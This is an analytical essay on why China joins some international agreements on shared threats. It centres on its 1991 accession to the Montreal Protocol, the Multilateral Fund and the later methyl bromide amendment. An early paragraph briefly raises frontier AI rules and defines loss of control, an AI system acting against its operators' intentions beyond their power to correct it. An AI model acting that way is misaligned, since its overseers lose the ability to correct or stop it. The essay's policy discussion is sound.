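# Do domestic gains explain when China joins agreements on shared global threats?

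## The explanation, its rivals and how to tell them apart

China belongs to several agreements on dangers that cross borders. It is a party to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, halons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to the 2005 International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's binding rules on reporting outbreaks. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, it sets its own national climate pledge (officially a nationally determined contribution), as the other parties do. But it stayed out of the 1997 Ottawa Treaty against landmines, and it opposed binding limits on its emissions up to the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. Political scientists use the word "regime" for the treaty, rules and bodies through which states handle one shared problem. They disagree about why China enters some regimes, resists others and changes its mind about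 a few.

One explanation, based on domestic politics, is that China joined agreements when doing so brought gains at home through aid, export access, cleaner air, new industries or better public health, and that other countries' fear of the threat had little influence on its decision. Joining here means signing or ratifying an agreement. The explanation does not cover compliance, which means carrying out the agreement afterwards, because the interests that favour signing may oppose doing what was promised.

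The dispute now also matters for artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to discuss common rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One danger they are discussing is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. If China joins agreements only when it gains domestically, foreign warnings about loss of control will not persuade it to join one on AI, and negotiators would do better to look for measures that some Chinese ministry or industry already wants.

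### A strong claim, a weak claim and the competition

A domestic co-benefit is a gain at home that a measure brings in addition to reducing the global threat. For example, burning less coal slows warming and also cleans the air in Chinese cities. According to the strong form of the explanation, China joins an agreement if and only if such gains alone outweigh the burden of joining. According to the weak form, domestic gains determine when China joins and how much it promises, but something else may have put the treaty on Beijing's agenda. A single case of China joining a burdensome agreement without gains at home would refute the strong form. Refuting the weak form takes a series of decisions, because it concerns the timing and extent of China's commitments.

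Aid and export access benefit people in China, but other members of a regime can offer or withdraw them, which they cannot do with the air over Beijing. If aid and export access counted as domestic gains, almost any accession would confirm the explanation, because governments rarely sign for nothing. It is clearer to use the term "side payment" for money, technology or market access that others offer in return for joining, and to treat side payments as a competing explanation. The obvious example is the Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs of giving up ozone-depleting substances.

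A state could also sign for reasons other than domestic gains. Its leaders may judge the threat serious for their own country as well as for others, a motive called shared threat recognition. If a treaty's members restrict trade with outsiders, a state may join simply to escape the penalty. It may also have a reputational motive, such as wanting to look responsible or avoid blame. Finally, scientists may persuade a government that it has misjudged the danger. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a cross-border network of specialists who share a view of a problem's causes and remedies, and Peter Haas applied the idea to CFCs in 1992.

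### Three theories of when states cooperate

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, asked why some governments press for strict environmental rules while others resist them. They sorted states by ecological vulnerability and abatement cost. Ecological vulnerability is the damage the problem does to a country's environment. Abatement cost is the spending that a government's position would require, as a share of national income, excluding the damage. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, later extended the scheme from negotiation to compliance.

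| Type of state | Vulnerability | Abatement cost | Position in negotiations | Compliance if it signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | High | Low | Demands strict rules | Full, or beyond what the treaty requires |
| Intermediate | High | High | In between | Medium |
| Bystander | Low | Low | In between | Medium |
| Dragger | Low | High | Resists | None to low |

A dragger may still sign an agreement. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect it to sign to extract resources from other countries or to influence the next agreement, and then to do little. On their theory, a signature alone is weak evidence that a government cares about the problem.

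The theory has a mixed record. It largely predicted how countries acted on the ozone layer. On acid rain in Europe, it explained the pushers well, but the other three groups mostly behaved in the same passive way. Ian Rowlands applied it to climate policy in 24 countries in 1995 and found that 11 acted as predicted. Random guessing among his three categories would have got about eight right, so this is weak support. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews on five industrialised countries, published in 1997, also pointed to vulnerability and cost, but added the convictions of individual leaders and, in Japan's case, a wish to play an active international role. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that their scheme gives a first estimate of where countries will stand, and that anyone who adds variables must show what those variables explain.

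Two of their amendments matter for China. First, they concede that damage alone may not spur a response, because decision makers act on a scientifically informed perception of the risk, which can change while the environment stays the same. In their example, China should become much keener to cut emissions if it came to see rising seas as a greater danger to its low-lying coast. Second, they expect governments to support stricter rules as technology makes abatement cheaper, and they found that countries with abatement equipment to sell favoured tougher regulation. The scheme has no separate place for co-benefits such as cleaner air, which have to be deducted from the cost of abatement. If China stopped being a dragger, it might have done so because it feared climate change more or because clearing the smog was worth the money anyway.

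Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, start from the vulnerability of a country's rulers rather than that of the country itself. They use "centrality" to mean how strongly an authoritarian government thinks an issue affects its chances of survival. They argue that since the 1970s the Chinese Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on nationalism, economic growth and public safety, so an issue is central when people can readily connect it with one of these. "Heterogeneity" is how much the public, industries, ministries and local governments disagree about what policy should be.

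The more central an issue is, the more effort the government will put into it abroad, the more willing it will be to act alone, and the harder it will find giving way under pressure. High heterogeneity should bring drawn-out negotiations, compensation for domestic losers and patchy implementation. Low heterogeneity can mean consensus, as over Taiwan, or that only one organised interest cares. Weiss and Wallace put the landmine ban in the second group, as the army wanted to keep its mines and China declined to sign. They class climate change as both central and contested, because it affects both growth and public health and because polluting industries and the local governments that depend on them object to the costs. On their reading, China's climate leadership results more from shifts between those two priorities than from principle.

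Jessica Chen Weiss has since drawn practical conclusions about pressure on China in a talk on her forthcoming book. *A World Safe for Autocracy*, a report by Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), summarises the talk. She argues that pressure backfires on central issues where the country is united. Where it is divided on a central issue, multilateral pressure can strengthen some Chinese constituencies against others. Pressure works best on peripheral issues, unless a powerful domestic group subverts the result.

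Explanations based on centrality risk being circular. An analyst can explain China's cooperation on climate by saying that public health had become the more pressing concern, and its backsliding by saying that growth had. Weiss and Wallace accept that an issue's centrality changes, and that ministries and firms try to change it by presenting their own demands as questions of national survival. The theory is testable only where the analyst can use evidence such as protests, surveys or internal debate to establish an issue's centrality independently of the policy being explained. Weiss and Wallace also acknowledge Alastair Iain Johnston's work on social pressure, which helps explain Chinese cooperation where no material benefit is apparent.

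The third theory explains China's conduct by conditions outside the country. In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) argued that a rising power's conduct depends on the strategic setting of each issue, specifically on its outside options (what it can expect without the regime) and its indispensability (whether the regime can function without it). If China's outside options are poor, the theory predicts that it will invest in the regime because it needs one. If its options are good and it is not indispensable, it will accept the existing arrangements and free ride on established powers' efforts. If its options are good and it is indispensable, it will hold out, threatening to withhold support until others make concessions. Kastner and colleagues used the argument to explain changes in Chinese policy on North Korea's nuclear programme and on financial regulation,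 and their book *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018) added climate negotiations and order in Central Asia.

Kastner and colleagues say their theory "abstracts away from domestic political dynamics within China". Yet, as Weiss and Wallace point out, they attribute Beijing's growing interest in climate cooperation to public awareness of air pollution, which made its outside options worse. This is a large concession, because the explanation then relies partly on a domestic factor that the theory was meant to leave out. Strategic position may still explain why a government that wants an agreement anyway should hold out first, which domestic gains cannot.

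Worsening smog, then, fits all three theories, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Foreign pressure is a better test because the theories predict different responses to it. Suppose other countries threaten to shut China out of a market unless it signs. Kastner and colleagues should expect China to become more cooperative, because its outside options have become worse. Weiss and Wallace would expect the response to depend on the issue, with defiance if the issue is central and unites the country. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would expect no change unless the threat altered the balance between damage and cost.

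### A condition for joining

The competing motives can go into one sum. A government that weighs gains against costs joins when

D + sA + P + T + R > C

where D is the domestic gain that comes with the measure whatever happens to the global threat, A is the harm worldwide that China's joining averts, and s is the share of that harm that would have fallen on China. P stands for side payments, T for the trade penalties that joining avoids and R for reputation. C is the cost, including political costs such as admitting foreign inspectors. Every term compares joining with staying out. Scientists have no term of their own because they work on the estimate of sA.

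The term sA is often smaller than a country's fear of the threat would suggest. If China's entry averts harm worth 20 (A), and a fifth of that harm would have struck China (s), then sA is 4 and the other 16 is a gain to the rest of the world. A small island state may greatly fear rising seas, but its sA is almost zero because its own emissions hardly matter. A is large for a country whose absence would make the regime collapse.

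The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, and describe no real treaty.

| Invented case | D | sA | P | T | R | Total | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a fund | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 12 | Joins |
| Same treaty, no fund | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | Stays out |
| No fund, ten years on, worse smog | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 12 | Joins |
| Grave threat, no gain at home | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 12 | Joins |
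| Gain at home and nothing else | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 12 | Joins |

For the treaty with a fund, removing the domestic gain lowers the total to 10, and removing either the averted harm or the payments lowers it to 11. China stays out in each case. One historian might find an industry ministry's memorandum, another a scientific assessment and another the aid agreement. Each could correctly show that China would have refused without the factor their document concerns, even though no single factor comes near 12 by itself.

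China's signature alone doesn't show which of the four "joins" rows explains it, but comparing cases can. Comparing the treaty with a fund to the same treaty without one isolates the effect of the money. Following the unfunded treaty over ten years isolates the effect of the smog, and the pattern over those years is the one the weak form predicts. The grave threat would refute the strong form, as would the treaty with a fund, where domestic gains cover less than half the cost. Actual treaties seldom differ in just one respect, so real comparisons will be rougher than these.

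A state's demand for money is poor evidence that it needed the money to join, because it may be bargaining. In the unfunded treaty, China needs a payment of just over 1 to make joining worthwhile, while other countries would gain 16 from its entry. Any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off, and an indispensable state can press for one near the upper end. It can do so even if its domestic gains alone would have been enough to make it join, as long as the others do not know that.

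The same arithmetic shows why China might join a treaty but not comply with it. Suppose that the fund pays in advance and that trade access and a good reputation come with membership. Once China has ratified, carrying out the treaty brings it only the domestic gain and the averted harm, 9 in all, against a cost of 12. China then benefits from cheating unless somebody is watching. If the fund instead pays in instalments, after verified cuts, compliance brings 13 and is worth the cost. Even then, the calculation applies only to the country as a whole. A factory owner saves money by breaking the rules and loses hardly anything if the regime suffers. Weiss and Wallace cite investigators who in 2018 traced new production of CFC-11, a banned chemical, to Chinese manufacturers that found the substitute more expensive and less effective.

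### When the threat is itself a domestic interest

All this assumes that we can tell D from sA, which is often hard. A government that joins a climate treaty to keep the sea out of its coastal cities is acting on both the global threat and a domestic interest. In APARC's summary of Weiss's view, China went from seeing carbon limits as a threat to growth to recognising that environmental catastrophe was a greater threat to the nation's stability. That shift could be a clear example of either threat recognition or regime self-interest.

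A workable test is whether the gain would remain if the global threat disappeared. People would want cleaner air even if the planet were not warming. Protection from rising seas would lose its purpose, so it belongs with threat recognition, even if the motive is domestic. Disease is harder to classify because the same virus endangers Chinese patients and foreigners, so it helps to separate detecting outbreaks from reporting them. A hospital network that spots outbreaks early is worth having for China's own sake. Also telling other governments promptly would mostly benefit other countries, so China's willingness to do that is the better test.

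This distinction makes the domestic explanation narrow enough to be worth testing. It is true that China acts on its own interests, but that explains little, and Weiss and Wallace expect it to resemble the United States in that respect. The narrower claim is that China joins agreements for co-benefits that would exist without the shared danger, while others attribute its decisions to the danger itself.

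Reputation raises a similar problem. An abstract of the book chapter *The Paris Agreement—China's Kind of (International) Order?* presents the agreement as a way for Beijing to gain international status from fighting pollution and upgrading its economy. If so, China had domestic reasons for the policies themselves, and the prospect of status could explain only why it made a public promise.

### What would count as evidence

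Speeches are poor evidence of a government's motives. A government that wants to look responsible at a summit will talk about common danger whether or not it believes in it, and one that must win over provincial officials will talk about jobs. Better evidence includes officials' estimates of costs and gains from before the decision, the order of events, and what happened after funding or attention shifted elsewhere.

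| Explanation | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic gains, strong form | China joins where prior estimates put co-benefits above cost, and only there | A costly accession with few co-benefits, or a refusal despite large ones |
| Domestic gains, weak form | Entry dates and promises follow changes in co-benefits while the threat and foreign offers stay level | Promises deepen when only foreign offers or the science have changed |
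| Shared threat recognition | Costly measures with no other use; internal assessments of the harm to China | Action confined to measures that would pay anyway |
| Side payments | Entry soon after an offer; refusal of similar treaties without one; effort that stops with the money | Entry before any offer, or effort that outlasts the funds |
| Avoided trade penalties | Exporters lobby for entry; China joins before restrictions bite | Equally quick entry where no penalty exists |
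| Reputation | Entry when China is isolated and conspicuous; weaker compliance where nobody can observe it | Refusal under heavy criticism; costly compliance out of public view |
| Persuasion by scientists | Officials revise their estimate of the harm after contact with experts, before prices or offers move | Policy shifts while the science stands still, or the science shifts and policy does not |

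Weiss and Wallace observe that divisions within the leadership's inner circle are often critical to authoritarian decisions, and that the papers recording them may not become available until much later. Explanations of recent agreements therefore have to rely more on dates, budgets and measured compliance than on accounts of what the leaders were thinking.

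## Why China joined the ozone treaty, 1986 to 1999

China's accession to the Montreal Protocol is unusually well documented. Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstructed the decision largely from Jimin Zhao's interviews with Chinese officials between 1997 and 2001. The officials were recalling events from at least six years earlier, and many worked for the environment agency that ran the ozone programme, so they had some reason to remember its motives favourably. But they also described quarrels between ministries and considerable confusion, which makes their account easier to believe.

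The ozone layer shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. When governments agreed the protocol in 1987, factories were using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans, and halons in fire extinguishers. The original text required members to halve their use of CFCs and hold their use of halons at the 1986 level. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay each step by ten years. The treaty mentioned helping them with substitutes but included no specific terms on money or technology.

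### The review of 1987

In 1984 Tang Xiaoyan, a chemist at Peking University, began studying the effects of ozone loss and how much China might contribute to it. Her work attracted national attention. It prompted Song Jian, head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to send observers to a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) meeting in Rome in May 1986, and so China entered the negotiations.

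The following year the State Council, China's cabinet, told the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) to coordinate a cost-benefit evaluation of signing. Zhao and Ortolano found that the ministries involved were preoccupied with trade. Article 4 of the protocol restricted trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing or made with them. If China stayed out, its refrigerator makers stood to lose their markets in every country that had joined.

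The Ministry of Light Industry wanted China to join because it supervised those refrigerator makers. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would displace Chinese chemicals and force factories to close, most of which had only just opened. China had twelve CFC plants by 1989 (Pfluger, 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Demand was growing so fast that the country still imported 40 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1991, so the ministry was defending an industry that expected to expand.

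The State Planning Commission also opposed joining. It believed that China lacked the money and technical skill to replace the chemicals, and that the treaty would slow economic growth. Light Industry replied that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm if substitutes were available.

That exchange pointed to a condition both sides could accept. If other countries supplied the substitutes and paid for the conversion, the Planning Commission's main objection would no longer apply and Light Industry would keep its export markets. The ministries decided that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries. Weiss and Wallace expect a divided government to compensate domestic losers, and here the ministries found a way to have other countries pay the compensation.

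### Holding out for a fund

At a conference in London in March 1989, China and India warned that they would not sign the protocol unless developed countries paid much of their costs. Later that year, at the first meeting of the protocol's members in Helsinki, Chinese delegates proposed an international fund for the ozone layer. China and India argued that rich countries had done most of the damage, and that poorer ones needed their own money for more urgent problems such as poverty and disease.

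China's bargaining power came mainly from the ozone-depleting chemicals it might produce later. In June 1990 the treaty's members still accounted for over 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption of these chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production, even if all four kept to the protocol's lenient terms for developing countries. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the London meeting that month that there could be no meaningful protocol without incentives for such countries. Britain offered the proposed fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

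The United States nearly prevented the deal. In May 1990 it opposed any new money, arguing that the World Bank already had enough, but it dropped its opposition in mid-June after its closest allies objected. A few days later, Chinese delegates estimated that complying would cost about $40 million for the first three years, close to Tolba's figure (*Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls*, Los Angeles Times, 1990).

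At the end of the month, governments adopted the London Amendments, which tightened the controls and created the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* set the fund's initial size at $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more as more countries joined. The Chinese delegate said he would recommend ratification. After the National People's Congress gave its approval, China deposited its instrument of accession on 14 June 1991.

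Within a week the members enlarged the fund to $200 million. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records that they did so because China had joined. The extra $40 million matched China's estimate from the year before, although it went into a common pool rather than directly to China.

China joined on a promise of funding, since the fund had so far received only $12.7 million and just two states had ratified the London Amendments. But it risked little, because the first binding limit on developing countries' CFCs, a freeze, would not apply until 1999. China could join, see how much money came and then decide how fast to cut. In 1996 the government was still saying that it would meet the protocol's requirements provided it received enough money and the technology it needed.

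The trade penalty had also not yet taken effect when China joined. Article 4 required a list of products containing the controlled chemicals, and the members adopted it only at their June 1991 meeting, days after China acceded. This timing supports the trade explanation, because China became a member before the restrictions on its exporters' products began.

### Would China have joined without the money?

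China could have demanded a fund without needing one, so the ministries' agreement of the late 1980s is better evidence of need. It settled an argument inside the government, and the fund addressed the Planning Commission's stated objection. But some of the officials also wanted China to lead developing countries in a campaign for aid, so even this agreement was partly a negotiating plan.

Pfluger compared China with India and found that the two countries differed in almost every domestic condition that might have affected their decisions on the treaty.

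| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using the chemicals | Large exporters in some sectors, small domestic firms in others | Mostly small or informal businesses, with few exports |
| Environment agency | Saw a chance to widen its powers | Expected a costly, difficult and unpopular task |
| Scientists | Urged leaders to join | Preferred to work on local pollution |
| International standing | Saw a chance to lead | Worried about sovereignty and dependence on foreign suppliers |

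China and India both refused to sign the 1987 text, and both delegations recommended joining once the London meeting had agreed on the fund. The role of China's exporters and scientists cannot explain why India changed its position at the same time. Pfluger concludes that payments and technology, backed by the threat of trade sanctions, determined both countries' decisions. Domestic differences may explain why China moved faster. India was still outside the treaty when China's accession affected the size of the fund in June 1991.

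Both countries faced the trade threat and the offer of payments together, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The trade threat, Article 4, had been in the treaty since 1987 without bringing either country in, which suggests that it wasn't enough alone. But exporters had not yet felt its effects, and it might have worked later without any fund. The case that the payments mattered is therefore good but not conclusive.

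### How the Multilateral Fund paid

The fund covers what the treaty calls incremental costs, the extra cost of providing a service without ozone-depleting substances rather than with them. If a refrigerator line that avoids CFCs costs $5 million and an equivalent CFC line costs $3 million, the incremental cost is $2 million. The first executive committee, which oversaw the spending, had seven members from countries the protocol treated as developing and seven from the rest. The World Bank administered the investment programme, the UN Development Programme helped with feasibility studies and technical assistance, and UNEP handled research and information. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) also carried out projects.

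Paying a country's incremental costs leaves it roughly where it would have been without the treaty. In the earlier condition for joining, the side payment P cancels much of the cost C. A modest gain from trade or reputation could then be enough to make joining worthwhile. This may be why the officials Zhao interviewed could give several different plausible reasons for joining.

To qualify for money, a developing country had to submit a national programme, set up an office to run it and report its progress every year. Tang Xiaoyan led the drafting of China's programme from 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Professor Xiaoyan Tang*. The State Council approved it in January 1993, and the fund's committee two months later.

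China met these procedural demands quickly, but its use of the chemicals kept growing. In 1996 production was 94 per cent above the targets in China's own programme, and consumption was 65 per cent above them. The overshoot did not breach the treaty, because the targets were voluntary, but it showed that the first five years of policy had largely failed.

Inexperience was part of the trouble. Each factory had to apply for its own grant, but NEPA had no standard application procedure in 1992 and 1993. Firms didn't know how to write a proposal, and the ministries could offer little help. The government had issued about 30 rules on ozone-depleting substances, but most were circulars, the lowest rank of Chinese regulation, and generally carried no penalties. Existing factories were mostly exempt from the rules.

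The information was also poor. Industrial ministries collected the figures for their own sectors and had a reason to overstate consumption, because higher figures could bring in more money. NEPA could not check the figures because it had kept the local environmental protection bureaus out of the programme until 1997. NEPA said this simplified management, but some bureaus thought it wanted to keep control of the fund's money.

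Another weakness of project funding was that national output could rise even when a project met the terms of its grant. Suppose ten factories each make 100 tonnes of halon a year, and the fund pays one to close. If the other nine each make 15 tonnes more to meet rising demand, national output rises from 1,000 to 1,035 tonnes a year.

The fund's secretariat introduced sector funding in 1995 to deal with such problems, and China applied it to halons in 1998 and then to CFC production and other sectors. Under this system, the executive committee approves a plan for a whole industry and commits to paying the total incremental cost. It releases the money in yearly instalments, on condition that the industry meets each year's target. If nine factories expand after the tenth closes, the government risks losing its next instalment, so it has a reason to stop them.

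China enforced the CFC plan with production quotas that shrank each year. Factories could sell their quotas to one another or to the government. China distributed the halon money by auction. Each factory named the price, in yuan per kilogram of ozone-depleting potential, at which it would close all or part of a production line. This unit counts a kilogram of halon 1211 as three kilograms of CFC-11. The agency accepted the lowest offers until the year's money ran out. Winners received the price they had asked, so a factory that felt sure of winning could ask for more than its true costs, but competition gave the others a reason to stay close to theirs.

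China's figures had improved by 1999, when it met that year's freeze on CFCs on time and the halon freeze well before its 2002 deadline. CFC consumption in 1999 was about 17 per cent below the freeze limit, and CFC production was slightly below it. Halon production and consumption were both about 44 per cent below their average for 1995 to 1997.

The freeze was easier to meet than it sounds because its baseline was the average for 1995 to 1997, which included the overshoot of 1996. The more China produced in those years, the more the treaty allowed it to produce afterwards. The drop in halons is stronger evidence of a real change in policy because it went far beyond what the freeze required.

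It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from sector funding. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, credits sector funding with closing major loopholes in the project system and with China eventually meeting the freeze. Zhao (2005), in *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries*, also gives weight to market-based rules and to the local bureaus, which had begun inspecting factories in 1997. These reforms overlapped, so national totals cannot show the effect of any one of them. Still, halons came under sector funding first and fell furthest, as one would expect if the funding worked, though the halon and CFC industries may have differed in other ways. Sector targets also cannot control production that inspectors never find, as the illegal CFC-11 of 2018 later showed.

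### Refrigerators and foam

Chinese manufacturers changed at different speeds under the same treaty. *Implementing the Montreal Protocol in China* (Zhao and Ortolano, 1999) compared household refrigerator makers with foam makers. The refrigerator makers did better, even though the foam factories needed relatively simple technical changes.

China's refrigerator makers had commercial reasons to switch from CFCs. They faced competition from multinational companies and advertising about CFC-free products, some of it misleading. Firms hoping to satisfy European requirements pressed the government for an environmental label, which it introduced in 1993. Some manufacturers qualified in 1994 after changing their production methods, and refrigerator exports rose. Many others followed because they expected the label to help them sell at home. By July 1998, 27 refrigerator makers had the label, out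 of fewer than 40 in the country.

Industry leaders have continued to give this explanation. Feng Jiang, then president of the China Household Electrical Appliances Association, said that exports would have suffered if the industry had not eliminated ozone-depleting substances, according to UNIDO's *China's story of eliminating Freon* (2019). He was speaking in hindsight and had an industry to promote, but his account agrees with the position Light Industry had taken before China joined. Dahe (2025) reports that the refrigerator industry had completely stopped using CFCs by July 2007, ahead of China's commitment.

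Most foam makers sold to local customers who had no reason to ask what was in the foam. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received nothing from the fund, and many had not heard of it or of the requirement to cut CFCs. The foam sector's consumption of ozone-depleting substances rose between 1991 and 1997.

Export competition is only one possible explanation for the difference between the refrigerator makers and the foam factories. The refrigerator makers were also bigger, better informed and better able to get help, and one large manufacturer, Haier, had been working with UNIDO since 1995. Foam factories lacked export customers, but many also lacked the money and knowledge to convert. A large foam exporter or a small refrigerator maker with only local customers would be a better test of whether export competition or these other advantages mattered more.

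The comparison shows that small factory owners learned little from China's accession. Foreign customers gave refrigerator makers a reason to comply whether or not inspectors visited. In the foam sector, the government had to supply both the incentive and the information, and for most of the decade it gave many firms neither. The fund could have made the most difference there, because no customers were demanding the change, but its application procedures favoured companies that already knew how to use them.

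### Scientists, reputation and the environment agency

The scientists' influence is clearest at the start. Without Tang's research, China might have entered the negotiations later. She co-chaired the protocol's international panel on environmental effects from 1993 to 2012, so she belonged to the kind of epistemic community Haas described.

But her work did not settle the argument in Beijing. Between 1987 and 1990, new assessments strengthened the scientific case, confirming that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica and finding ozone losses elsewhere, yet China did not sign. It announced that it would join when governments had agreed on the fund.

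Remarks from before China joined the treaty show how a government could accept that ozone loss threatened its own country and still put the economic case for CFCs first. A spokesman for the environment agency, whom Pfluger quotes from an earlier study, said that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

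The role of reputation is harder to assess. Some officials felt that China had an international duty to cut production, and Zhao and Ortolano list appearing cooperative among the aims that joining served. But China stayed conspicuously outside the treaty for almost four years, which would have been uncomfortable for a government anxious to avoid blame. It may have cared more about how other developing countries saw it. By holding out with India for a fund, China could strengthen its claim to speak for them and still present itself as responsible once it had joined.

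There is better evidence that reputation affected China's behaviour as a member. In 1994, when the fund was short of money, China offered to wait for its own payments so that other countries could receive theirs. It spent about $2.2 million hosting the members' meeting in Beijing in 1999, where President Jiang Zemin promised further work on the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the protocol, praised China as one of its most cooperative and conscientious parties. Much of what he praised was visible abroad, such as China submitting its national programme early and creating a high-level task force, while the failures in small foam factories attracted less attention.

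NEPA had its own reasons to support the treaty. Several stronger ministries had wanted to run the programme and argued that NEPA had little experience of managing projects. Once it won the job, NEPA could use the fund to train staff, allocate money and prove itself. By 1999 its ozone office had more than 40 employees, half of them temporary, while the whole agency had a staff of only about 200. The government had raised the agency to full ministerial rank in 1998, renamed it the State Environmental Protection Administration and given it powers over environmental treaties that the Foreign Ministry had held.

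Pfluger treats this ambition as one of the pressures that led China to ratify. Zhao and Ortolano use it mainly to explain compliance, which fits their evidence better because the staff, budget and new powers all came after accession. The agency was also too weak to bring about ratification alone. When it later pressed for China to accept further amendments to the protocol, opposition over methyl bromide, a widely used farm pesticide, delayed ratification for years.

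Ambition could also damage compliance. NEPA protected its control of the programme by keeping the local bureaus out, but lost the inspectors who might have told it what factories were doing. One bureau first heard of a project when officials asked it to approve the finished factory. The bureau refused to certify it, which delayed the factory by six months.

### Is "co-benefit" the right name?

The gains that persuaded China's ministries were domestic in the sense that they went to Chinese factories and officials. But they were not co-benefits as defined earlier, because a co-benefit must be worth having even if the global threat disappears. Without a damaged ozone layer, there would have been no fund and no treaty under which to restrict trade in Chinese refrigerators.

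Few domestic gains remain once they are set aside. Replacing CFCs did not clean the air in Chinese cities the way burning less coal does. UNIDO estimates that its projects helped refrigerator and air-conditioner makers improve energy efficiency by up to 12 per cent, which would be worth having even without the benefit to the ozone layer. But Zhao and Ortolano do not list this among the benefits that officials weighed in 1987. NEPA's growth was a domestic political gain, but it depended heavily on foreign money. Protection from ultraviolet radiation would have benefited China greatly, but it falls under shared threat recognition.

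The fund was a side payment, and the exporters wanted to avoid a trade penalty. The ozone case counts against the strong form of the domestic explanation, because China joined an agreement whose co-benefits were worth far less than it cost. The case also gives little support to the weak form, because the main change between 1987 and 1991 was in what foreigners were offering, and China's position changed with it.

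Domestic politics still determined which offer would work. The Planning Commission objected to the cost, the Chemical Industry ministry worried about its factories, and the Light Industry ministry wanted to export. An offer of money and technology, combined with a threat to exports, addressed all three. If the Planning Commission had objected to foreign inspectors instead, the same $40 million might have achieved nothing.

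## Four comparison treaties, 1992 to 2013

China joined the ozone treaty in 1991 in response to an offer of money and a threat to its exports, and the treaty brought few co-benefits. China faced different circumstances with four other agreements, which covered a farm pesticide, nuclear tests, greenhouse gases and mercury. The possible domestic gains from these agreements ranged from none to substantial.

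| Agreement | Domestic interests | What the domestic explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen Amendment to the ozone treaty, 1992 | Farmers would lose a pesticide that worked | China stays out until giving it up becomes cheaper |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | The weapons programme would lose its tests, and nobody at home would gain | China refuses |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | A limit on emissions would threaten growth | China refuses a limit, but may join if exempt |
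| Minamata Convention on mercury, 2013 | Equipment for cleaner air already removed some mercury | China accepts controls on coal plants and resists costlier ones |

Such predictions are easy to write once the outcomes are known, so a case that fits them is weaker evidence than one that doesn't.

### Methyl bromide

Farmers use methyl bromide gas to rid soil of worms, fungi and weeds before planting, and warehouses use it to kill insects in stored grain. The ozone treaty's members added it to their list of controlled substances at Copenhagen in 1992 but set no timetable for developing countries. In 1995 they agreed that those countries would freeze their use in 2002 at the average for 1995 to 1998. In 1997 they added a 20 per cent cut by 2005 and a phase-out by 2015.

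China's environment agency wanted to ratify promptly, but the Agriculture Ministry and the State Tobacco Monopoly objected on practical grounds. Zhao and Ortolano explain that methyl bromide works on almost any pest in almost any conditions, while the alternatives often suit only one crop or one pest. Other countries had replaced it in most uses, but Chinese officials wanted to test the substitutes in China's soils and climate.

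*National phase out of Methyl Bromide*, a plan that UNIDO later drew up with the Chinese government, shows how hard it would be for farmers to give up the gas. The strawberry growers who used it had plots averaging 400 square metres. Many farmers lacked the power and piped water for drip irrigation, so they flooded their fields, which spread disease from plant to plant. Demand for the gas was also growing, so domestic interests were, if anything, turning further against the amendment. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, traditional crops became less competitive and farmers put up more greenhouses, where growing the same vegetable year after year let pests build up in the soil.

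The opponents wanted proof that the substitutes worked before they agreed to join the ozone treaty. The treaty's Multilateral Fund had already supported two small training and research projects, but it would not finance demonstration projects to test the substitutes until China ratified.

China acceded on 22 April 2003, more than ten years after the Copenhagen meeting, according to the United Nations' record of the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Brazil had ratified in 1997 and Indonesia in 1998. India acceded seven weeks before China.

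China most likely changed its position because the opponents of ratification stood to receive most of the money. In its plan, UNIDO estimated that equipment, training and contingencies would cost about $65.9 million. It subtracted $25.8 million in expected savings on running costs, which left $40.1 million, and requested $17.2 million of that for a first phase. Tobacco accounted for $48.9 million of the $55.8 million to be spent on equipment. The tobacco monopoly and the Agriculture Ministry, which had opposed ratification, would join the environment agency in a working group and run the programme in their own sectors.

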